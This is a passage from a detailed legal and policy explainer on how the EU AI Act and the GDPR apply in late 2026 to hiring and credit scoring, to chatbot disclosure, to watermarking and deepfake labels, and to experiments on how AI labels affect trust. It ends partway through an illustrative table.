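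Providers had clear reasons to want a delay. Without it, the software firm would have had to redesign its tool by August with no official standard to follow, and possibly without a national authority to ask for advice. The draft classification guidelines appeared only two and a half months before the original date. The European Union concluded in the amendment that keeping this date would have raised costs significantly without justification. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, whose credit scoring is also on the high-risk list, were pleased to have more time.

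But applicants have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, while companies already use the tools. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the delay's effect on fundamental rights and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The objection is strong because nobody needs a technical standard to tell applicants that software will rank them, or to assign a trained recruiter to check the result. Lawmakers could have postponed the provider's technical requirements and let these simpler duties begin on time.

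In the meantime, discrimination law and the GDPR still apply to employers, who also may not infer applicants' emotions from their faces. But an applicant who suspects discrimination usually needs some evidence, and the rules requiring the logs, documentation and notices that might provide it do not apply until later.

The high-risk rules may never apply to some tools, because systems already on the market by the new date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so the logistics company would not have to inform applicants under these rules if it used an exempt tool.

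Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Recruitment software changes often, and a provider might replace the language model inside its tool every year. A new model that ranks people differently looks like a significant change, while a new colour scheme clearly is not. Frequent updates that each alter the rankings slightly fall between the two, and providers will have good reason to call them maintenance.

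The new dates are also fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The European Union expects the Commission to have the necessary support ready in time, but the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines. Their work is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). These standards matter to job applicants because they could largely determine how thoroughly a provider has to look for bias.

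## Credit scoring and the right to an explanation

Like job applicants, people who are refused a loan because of an AI score have to wait until December 2027 for most of the AI Act's protection. But they can already use older rights under the GDPR, which the EU Court of Justice has strengthened in two judgments about credit agencies.

Suppose Ana asks her bank for €9,000 to replace a broken boiler. The bank gets her credit score, 540, from a credit agency that calculates it with an AI system. The bank's software requires at least 580 and refuses the loan without any employee looking at her application.

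### Why credit scoring is high-risk but legal

Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) explain that such assessments often determine whether people can get essential services, and that they can discriminate. These services include loans, housing, electricity and telecommunications. A credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even when a bank makes the lending decision.

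The Commission's draft leaves out loans for leisure or travel, premium credit cards and borrowing to trade in securities, but the provider has to show that it intends its system solely for such products. Systems that only set a price are also outside this entry, even if they use a credit score, but a system that assesses borrowers and sets their interest rates in one process is high-risk. The pricing exclusion is hard to justify from Ana's point of view, because an offer at 25% interest might be as useless to her as a refusal.

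Ana's score resembles social scoring because it reflects years of her behaviour and leads to worse treatment. But the ban on social scoring does not apply if the data are relevant to credit and the treatment is justified and proportionate. According to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, lenders may use people's income, expenses and other financial circumstances if they comply with consumer protection law. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive forbids them to use sensitive data, such as health data, or information from social networks. A credit agency that used unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan would break the ban.

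It is less clear whether the agency may use Ana's address. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems mentions age, education and place of residence as possible data for a credit assessment, while the directive refers to financial and economic circumstances. German law allows addresses in a score but forbids scores based on addresses alone. Even if postcodes help predict repayment, lowering Ana's score because of hers could indirectly discriminate against an ethnic group concentrated in her neighbourhood.

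Annex III makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. Such a system checks whether an application is genuine, for example by looking for altered payslips, rather than estimating whether the applicant will repay. Fraud detection must be its main purpose, but the bank may also use the results in its credit assessment. One argument for the exception is that detailed explanations would help forgers. But if the software wrongly flagged Ana's payslip as forged, she would lose the loan without the AI Act's rights to a notice and an explanation, and would have to rely on the GDPR.

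### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are legal only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

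Credit agencies could argue that they only supply a score and that the lender makes the decision. SCHUFA, a private German agency, made this argument against a woman identified in court papers as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA provided negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

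The Court of Justice, or CJEU (2023), held that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused consumers with an insufficient score, so the score affected people significantly. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

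Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only if it has one of the three justifications. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The word "strongly" leaves room for dispute, because the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. Ana's case is easy, since the software refuses everyone below 580. If a loan officer weighed the score against her payslips and savings and often overruled it, the agency's score would probably not be a decision. If an employee signed every refusal without really reviewing it, the Court's reasoning suggests that the score would still be a decision, because it would still determine the outcome.

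### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

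CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain how it had assessed her. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019, when the court found that it had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already complied. CK challenged that decision in court. The court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. The court asked the EU Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required, and what to do about trade secrets.

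In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let them see which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK, the woman who had been refused a contract, how far different data about her would have changed the result. The credit agency also had to explain why the score it gave her differed from the one that had apparently led to the refusal.

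Companies can't refuse to give an explanation simply by calling the information a trade secret. They have to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access as a rule if it would endanger a trade secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this.

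The decision is a good compromise, because most people could do little with a formula. But a readable explanation can still be false or leave out an embarrassing factor, and CK had already received one answer that did not fit the facts. She can check the data about herself, but an authority or a court may have to check the calculation.

### Two explanations of Ana's refusal

Ana asks why she did not get the loan. This invented answer would be useless to her:

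> Your application did not meet our lending criteria. Our partner calculated your score using a recognised statistical method that gives appropriate weight to many personal and financial factors. The details are a trade secret.

Ana cannot tell which data counted against her, whether they are correct or what she could change. Adding three pages of equations would not help. The next answer would probably be adequate:

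> Our software refused your application because your score was 540 and we require 580. No employee reviewed it. The credit agency calculated the score from your payment history, your current debts and the age of your bank account. Your score was low mainly because you paid a €180 phone bill 70 days late in March 2025 and you owe €4,700 on a credit card with a €5,000 limit. Without the late payment, your score would have been 575, which is still too low. If your card balance had been below €2,500, your score would have been 590 and we would have approved the loan. If any of this is wrong, or you want an employee to reconsider the decision, you can reply to this letter.

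Ana might now remember that she had disputed the phone bill. She also learns that correcting this entry alone would not be enough, but paying off part of her card debt would. The letter does not reveal the formula or anyone else's data.

The bank and the agency would have to write the explanation together, because the agency knows what lowered the score and the bank knows the threshold. If they do not, Ana may have to write to both.

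### What the AI Act adds

Article 26(11), the source of the notice that employers will owe job applicants, also covers credit scoring. Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

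The main advantage of Article 86 over the GDPR is that it also covers decisions a person makes with the help of AI. It would apply if a loan officer had seriously considered Ana's score before refusing her. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 also has a gap much like the one in the SCHUFA case, because it concerns decisions that the deployer takes. In the European Commission's example of a credit agency that passes scores to lenders, the agency is the deployer, but the lender takes the decision. Ana's bank could argue that it only bought a score, and the agency could argue that it did not refuse anyone a loan. A court might close the gap by treating the score as a decision, as the CJEU did under the GDPR, but the AI Act's wording does not guarantee this.

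Lenders will also have to carry out the same fundamental rights assessment as public employers, because Article 27 exempts most private companies but not those that use AI for credit scoring. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something does go wrong. For example, a bank might find that recent immigrants get low scores because they have no credit history in the country, and let them submit foreign bank records instead. Lenders do not have to publish the results. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets them reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that the GDPR may already require.

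### Which rights Ana can use now

| Right | Whom Ana asks | Usable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to her data, and an explanation of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | Agency and bank | Yes |
| Human intervention and a chance to contest an automated decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Whoever made the decision | Yes |
| Explanation and human review of a credit assessment (Consumer Credit Directive) | Bank | Yes, if her country has implemented the directive |
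| Notice that a high-risk system was used (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | Nobody; the deployer must tell her | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| Complaint about a breach of the AI Act (Article 85) | Market surveillance authority | Yes, but only about rules that already apply |
| Explanation of the AI system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Deployer | Almost certainly not |

It is harder to say whether Article 86 applies yet. The amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. Ana could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

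Ana probably cannot use the right to an explanation in Article 86 yet. The right depends on a high-risk system, and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, does not apply to them until 2 December 2027. Article 111 also supports this reading, because its exemption for systems already on the market covers every scoring system in use today. Because of that exemption, Ana may still have no right to an explanation in 2028 if the agency has left its system largely unchanged.

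Ana can already complain under Article 85, for example if she suspects that the agency used her social media posts and that the score is therefore banned social scoring. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not guarantee her a ruling on her own case. A complaint to the data protection authority is stronger because she can challenge its decision in court, where the CJEU requires a full judicial review.

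The GDPR rights could become weaker. According to EDRi (2026), the Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi also objected to new grounds for refusing access requests. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a Council draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22, but that draft was not the final law.

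### Do people have to know their rights?

Ana will get an explanation under the GDPR only if she asks for one. A common argument for educating the public about AI law is that rights like this one, which depend on a request or complaint, are worth little to people who have never heard of them.

The EU's March 2019 Eurobarometer survey on the GDPR gives this argument some support. In it, 65% of respondents had heard of the right to access their data, but only 41% had heard of a right to have a say in automated decisions, and fewer than one in ten said they had used it. Only 20% knew which public authority was responsible for data protection. However, the survey is old, and low use does not prove ignorance, since many respondents had probably never had an automated decision to contest. A survey of people recently refused credit would be much better evidence.

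The argument is weaker for rules that do not depend on a request. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so an authority can act against an unlawful scoring system without hearing from Ana. A few determined people can also help others who have never heard of them. OQ's complaint led to a ruling that applies to credit agencies across the EU.

But OQ and CK waited years for answers even though they knew their rights. OQ complained in October 2018, and the EU ruling came in December 2023. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that decision in 2025. Their main problem was that the agencies resisted and, in each case, an authority decided that the agency had done enough, and better public knowledge would not have solved that.

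Most borrowers would find it more useful to learn about their rights in the refusal letter than in a general campaign years earlier. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to tell refused applicants if the assessment was automated, and how to contest it. The AI Act's preamble says that deployers should mention the right to an explanation when they notify people that a high-risk system is being used on them. If the deployer is a credit agency, though, an applicant could receive that notice from a company they have never dealt with, mistake it for advertising and throw it away.

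## Chatbots, deepfakes and AI-written text

Ana's bank does not yet have to tell her that an AI system scored her, but if she complains through the chatbot on its website, she must be told that she is writing to a machine. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains four duties besides the notices for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When | Exceptions |
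|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Provider | Anyone who interacts with the system | By the first interaction | It is obvious; authorised criminal investigations |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-made content and offer a way to detect them | Provider | Anyone who may come across the content | Marks from the start; a result when someone checks | Standard editing; no substantial change; authorised criminal investigations |
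| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Anyone who sees or hears them | By the first exposure | Authorised criminal investigations; lighter rules for art, satire and fiction |
| Disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Readers | By the first exposure | Human review plus editorial responsibility; authorised criminal investigations |

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began.

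The exception for criminal investigations requires a law that authorises the use and protects other people's rights. Under such a law, police could let an undercover AI agent talk to suspects. But a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still needs a notice telling people that they are talking to a machine.

### Chatbots and agents

If the bank bought a finished chatbot, the software firm that sold it is responsible for notifying Ana. If the bank had the chatbot built and runs it under its own name, the bank is the provider and is responsible for the notice itself.

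The duty covers AI systems that are meant to interact directly with people, including telephone assistants, companion robots and social media bots. An automatic out-of-office email is not AI, so it needs no notice. A reply that an employee drafts with AI, properly reviews and then sends also needs no notice. But the provider can't avoid the duty just because an employee could step in.

A line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start of the chat is normally enough. The European Commission does not accept a sentence in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant" on its own, or a technical remark that the service uses language models. It expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or become attached, as with health advice or AI companions. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

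AI agents that carry out tasks for their users have to identify themselves to the people they deal with. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table would have to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is calling for. A provider could challenge the requirement to disclose whom the agent is calling for, because Article 50 only requires people to be informed that they are interacting with an AI system.

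Providers don't have to give the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt", such as a coding assistant for professional developers or a character in a single-player game. It says the exception does not apply to services open to the general public if children, older people or people with disabilities might find the interaction less obvious. The exception therefore covers few consumer products. But a one-line notice takes almost no effort to add, and few providers will go to court to avoid it.

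### Which content needs a mark

Providers of AI systems that generate images, video, audio or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This applies even if the content is not deceptive. For example, a picture of a dragon on a birthday card needs such a mark, but not a visible label.

Edits that leave the substance of the content alone are exempt:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
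|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Rewriting a text in a different style and structure |
| Translating an article | Summarising an article |
| Removing red eyes or blurring faces | Removing a person so that the photo's meaning changes |
| Colouring a black-and-white film | Changing someone's body shape or skin colour |
| Reducing noise in a recording | Imitating a specific person's voice |

The exemption for translations is generous, since the AI chooses every word of the new text. The European Commission also exempts computer code, outputs of only a few words or numbers, and certain technical documents kept within a company.

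### How the marks work and how they fail

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary code for industry, is the main official source on marking techniques. It concludes that no single technique is good enough for most content, and generally requires two.

**Signed metadata** is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The generator records that the content is AI-made and adds a digital signature calculated from the file with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the file or the record has changed. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers the open standard C2PA the only technology that fits the Code's description.

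Metadata is precise but easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and many websites delete it when people upload a file, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a picture is real. Plain text in a chat window has nowhere to store metadata.

**Invisible watermarks** are changes to the content itself. In an image, the generator alters pixels slightly in a pattern that people cannot see but a detector can find. The pattern can survive a screenshot or compression.

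A text watermark has to be in the choice of words. Suppose a secret rule marks half of the possible words at each point as favoured, and the model picks a favoured word 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 50-word passage from the model would contain about 30 favoured words, but roughly one in ten human passages of that length would have at least as many by chance. A 200-word passage from the model would contain about 120, a count that about one in 350 human passages would reach. A 1,000-word passage would contain about 600, which fewer than one in a billion human passages would reach.

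Short texts are therefore hard to classify reliably. If a school used 120 favoured words as its cut-off and checked 7,000 honest answers of 200 words each, it would wrongly flag about 20 of them. It would also miss about half of any AI-written answers of the same length. Bontcheva and colleagues do not require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). They also let providers restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead.

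Paraphrasing or translating a text can destroy its watermark, and running a picture through another AI model can remove the picture's watermark too. Someone could also copy a watermark onto a genuine photo to make it look fake, which would help a politician deny a real event. The Code requires providers to test their marks against plausible attacks of these kinds.

**Fingerprinting and logging** leave the content unchanged. The provider keeps a record of what its system has produced and checks suspicious content against that record. A fingerprint is a condensed description of an image or recording that still matches after small changes to the original, while a log normally stores text word for word. Both methods can recognise only that provider's output, and storing everything users generate is expensive and bad for their privacy. The Code allows these methods only as a supplement.

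Forensic detectors look for traces of AI in unmarked content, but Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider them mature enough to meet the legal standard.

All of these methods work only if the provider cooperates. Open-source systems have to comply with Article 50, but a developer who publishes only a model, rather than a complete system, does not. Someone who runs such a model at home can leave the watermark out.

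### What counts as a deepfake

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. A realistic synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating the staff is a deepfake, even if the executive approved every word. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because it would not appear authentic. An advertisement needs no label if it shows a real car against an AI-generated background, but it does need one if the car is AI-generated and looks better than the one on sale.

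The European Commission interprets "existing" in the AI Act's definition of a deepfake to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented influencer also counts. This fits the rule's purpose, because a picture of an invented flood victim can mislead donors as easily as a picture of a real one. But it strains the definition's wording, and a company fined over an invented person would have a reasonable argument against this interpretation.

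Works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it must not spoil them. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor could carry the disclosure in its opening credits, and a gallery could print it on the exhibition leaflet. If a work is both creative and informative, the normal rules apply. This matters for documentaries, where viewers may mistake an invented scene for archive footage.

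A label does not make a deepfake legal. Sexual deepfakes that fall under the 2026 ban stay illegal with one.

### AI-written text and the editor's exception

The duty to disclose AI-written text applies only if a deployer publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, and its examples include a summary of a town council's decision, a comparison of diets for people with a disease, and a listed company's report to investors. The duty does not cover novels, most advertising, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

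AI-written text needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

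A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without telling its readers, as long as an editor has checked it. The best argument for this is that someone is still answerable for any mistakes. But readers can't tell from a missing label whether a journalist wrote the article.

The exception is also hard to police. Under the Code, publishers describe their review process but do not have to document the review of each article. If a website publishes hundreds of unchecked articles a day, an authority could probably prove it from the number of articles alone, but it would have much more trouble with a site that publishes ten.

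### One image, from the model to a social network

Suppose a news site uses an AI image generator to illustrate an article about a possible deal. The picture looks realistic and shows a minister shaking hands with a protest leader at a meeting that never took place.

The company behind the generator is the provider, so it must mark the picture and offer a detector. If it follows the Code, the file will contain signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

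The news site is the deployer and must put a visible label on the picture, because readers cannot see the provider's marks. The employee who typed the prompt has no separate duty. The site must label the picture even if an editor approved it, because the exception for editorial review covers only text. If AI had also written the article and the editor had checked it, the article would not need a label.

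A reader then takes a screenshot, crops out the label and posts the picture on a social network with the caption "They've done it!" The reader has no duty under Article 50 because they only shared the picture. The screenshot doesn't keep the metadata. The watermark may have survived, but other people would have to suspect the picture and find the right detector to check for it.

The social network does not have to label the picture under Article 50 either, because it only distributes what others have made. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to deal with systemic risks, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure.

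The result would be much the same if the reader had made the picture. The Commission's examples of personal use include generating deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. Only someone who regularly earns money from such posts, or otherwise acts professionally, would have to label them. On this reading, a private person can show a million people an unlabelled deepfake of a minister, while a company has to label a synthetic video of its chief executive that only its staff will see. Most of the users who asked Grok to put women in bikinis would not have had to label the pictures either, although Grok's provider would now have to mark them.

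The EU Court of Justice might not accept this. In an older data protection case, it held that publishing people's data on the open internet was not a purely personal activity. The AI Act's exemption also uses the words "purely personal", and a public post about a minister doesn't fit that description well.

### The Code of Practice and the common icon

The European Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the work on it. More than 187 participants from industry, research, civil society and governments took part, according to the Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Code has two sections, one for providers and one for deployers.

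Providers who sign must offer their detectors for free, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. IPTC points out that fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each provider's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this by building a shared detector, using a common method for sending queries to the right detector, or adding a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use.

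The final Code encourages providers to record the tools and editing steps used to make a picture, but it does not require a full history. WITNESS, a human rights group, argued in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) for making information about tools and editing steps compulsory while protecting data that could identify the people involved. That distinction seems sensible, because a photographer may need to stay anonymous, but the name of an editing program rarely puts anyone in danger.

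The Code offers deployers a free icon with the letters "AI". One version adds the word "generated" for content made entirely by AI, another adds "modified" for content that AI has partly changed, and a third has only the letters. Deployers may design their own label, but its main element must be "AI", or the equivalent abbreviation if national law requires another language. The label could go in the top right corner of a picture, for example. On a video, it must appear at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. Audio must include a short spoken notice or, if the deployer explains it to the public, a recognisable sound.

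The Commission's AI Office tested several icon designs on people in a number of member states. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, people noticed all of them, but versions with an added word were significantly more noticeable and clear. The letters "AI" alone could mean anything from a retouched sky to an invented speech. The Code still lets deployers use the plain icon and only encourages them to add a word.

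### Who has signed, and what they gain

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers; some signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites. Two companies known for image generation, xAI and Midjourney, are not on the list.

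The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI-made content will carry a mark. Many signatories are small agencies and consultancies, and a single popular image generator probably produces more pictures than all of them together.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. The European Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the Code and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but signatories can expect authorities to focus on whether they follow the Code, and authorities may reduce a fine for a company that has followed it.

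These advantages depend on an official finding that the Code is adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, made that finding in July. The original Act had allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would have made the code generally valid across the EU. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission instead assesses whether a code is adequate. If a code is inadequate, the Commission can still adopt common rules that bind every provider and deployer concerned.

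### The grace period that ended in December

Older generative systems had extra time, until 2 December, only for marking their output and providing a means of detecting the marks. A chatbot from 2025 that also generated pictures had to identify itself as AI starting in August, but its pictures could remain unmarked until December.

Providers and deployers do not have to mark or label pictures and recordings made before 2 August. For text, the duty depends on the date of publication. If a website generated an article on vaccines in July and published it in September without human review, it had to disclose that AI wrote it.

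The much longer exemption for older high-risk systems does not extend to the transparency duties in Article 50. A recruitment chatbot that was on the market early enough to be exempt from the high-risk requirements must still tell applicants that it is a machine.

### How many generators mark their images?

The best baseline is *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025), which examined 50 widely used AI image generators before the duties applied. It found adequate watermarking in 19 of them (38%) and adequate deepfake labelling in four (8%).

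None of the other systems was breaking Article 50 at the time. Even now, the labelling figure would be an imperfect measure of compliance, because the duty to label falls on deployers, and customers may add labels themselves when a generator has no labelling function. The watermarking figure is more worrying, because marking is the provider's own duty and 31 of the 50 systems lacked adequate marking about 17 months before that duty began.

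A missing mark found in an audit before 2 December 2026 did not prove a breach if the generator was already on the market in August. Audit results also depend on which copy is tested, since a mark that a detector finds in a fresh download may be gone after someone crops and compresses the picture. Bontcheva and colleagues let providers test their marks against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, so two companies could both report good results from tests of very different difficulty.

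Outsiders can check the marks without a company's permission. A researcher can generate a thousand pictures, crop and compress them, and run them through the detector, which signatories must let researchers use free and without limit. Visible labels are much harder to audit, because a researcher counting the deepfakes that lack one first has to know which pictures are deepfakes, and the fakes without labels or marks are the hardest to find.

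## Experiments on AI labels and trust

A label doesn't help people who overlook it or draw the wrong conclusion from it, even if nobody has cropped it out. Researchers test for these problems by randomly assigning people to groups, showing each group the same content with or without a label, and comparing their answers. Of the experiments below, only the AI Office's own tests used the EU icon, but several others used very similar wording.

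### Do people notice and understand labels?

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others with a label in a small banner under the picture. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

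The participants understood the labels fairly well. Those who saw a banner saying that AI had generated the picture rated it more helpful for understanding how the picture was made than those whose banner said the picture could mislead people. The difference was 0.65 standard deviations, which means that a typical person in the first group gave a higher rating than about 74% of the second. But some participants said they had missed the banner at first glance, even though they saw only one post.

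People also tend to believe AI labels. In two online experiments with political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels made people think humans had been less involved in making a picture, whether or not AI had made it.

The AI Office's tests found that adding a word to the EU icon made it clearer. The tests also covered trust and whether people thought the content was authentic, but the Code of Practice gives no figures for either. The tests are good evidence that people can see and read the icon, but not that it helps them judge a picture.

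### "Made with AI" or "misleading"?

The EU icon describes how content was made. Wittenberg and colleagues compared this kind of label with one that warns that the content is misleading.

In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile. A "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23, although the gap between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. The second experiment varied the wording more systematically. Mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18 on average, and adding that the picture "could mislead people" lowered it by 0.14. A label with both messages lowered it by 0.34, still a modest effect.

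The wording seemed to matter more for what people said they would do. The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on willingness to share the post in either experiment, while all three labels that did not mention AI reduced it in the first. But the effects on sharing were smaller in the second experiment, and many of its effects on behaviour were no longer significant after Wittenberg and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The evidence that warnings about harm change behaviour more than AI labels do is therefore much weaker than the evidence that both kinds of label reduce belief.

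Someone also has to decide that content is misleading before it gets a harm label. Under the AI Act the deployer attaches the label, and a company that publishes a deceptive video is unlikely to call it misleading.

### True claims and unlabelled pictures

Every picture in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, so participants who became more sceptical were always right to do so. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used a design that could also detect whether labels made people doubt true claims. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people, of whom 682 lived in the EU and the rest in the United States. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half included six AI-generated pictures and six human-made ones.

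The control group saw no labels. A second group saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. A third group saw the same label, but one in three pictures was labelled wrongly. For each post, participants said whether they believed the claim.

Labels helped participants reject false claims with AI pictures, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. The coefficients that Höltervennhoff and colleagues published imply a drop of roughly five percentage points and a rise of roughly three. Participants seem to have treated an "AI-generated" label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

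The results showed no robust difference between Europeans and Americans. However, the European participants were fluent in English and belonged to an online panel, and about 70% were under 35, so they were not representative of the EU population.

Labels can also make people doubt accurate text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. They took the label to mean that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false. That assumption is a good reason for deployers to use the version of the EU icon that says "modified" where it applies.

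In a study of science posts, labels made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible, according to The Debrief. This contradicts the other experiments on false content, so the study needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

It is less certain that labels make unlabelled content more believable. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found this effect with pictures, but they note that Altay and Gilardi did not find it with headlines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that earlier research on warnings about disputed news did find the effect, and that it persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

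The effect, if real, could matter a great deal, because many deepfakes have no label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examined posts collected from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. Among 400 posts found with keywords such as "war" and "migrants", it identified 43 deepfakes, of which the platforms had labelled only 14. The sample is small, and a missing label did not necessarily break the law.

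The AI Act's exceptions for edited text and personal use would leave much AI-made content without a visible label even if everyone followed the rules. A reader who takes a missing label as proof of authenticity would therefore sometimes be wrong.

### Less trust can mean better judgement

Labels should be judged by whether they help people believe true things and reject false ones. A label that does this is useful even if it lowers trust, which politicians often say labels will protect.

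Suppose someone reads 100 posts, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. The table gives invented results for two labels.

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | All posts believed | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 54 | 30 | 84 | 64 |
| Label A | 51 | 12 | 63 | 79 |
| Label B | 39 | 24 | 63 | 55 |

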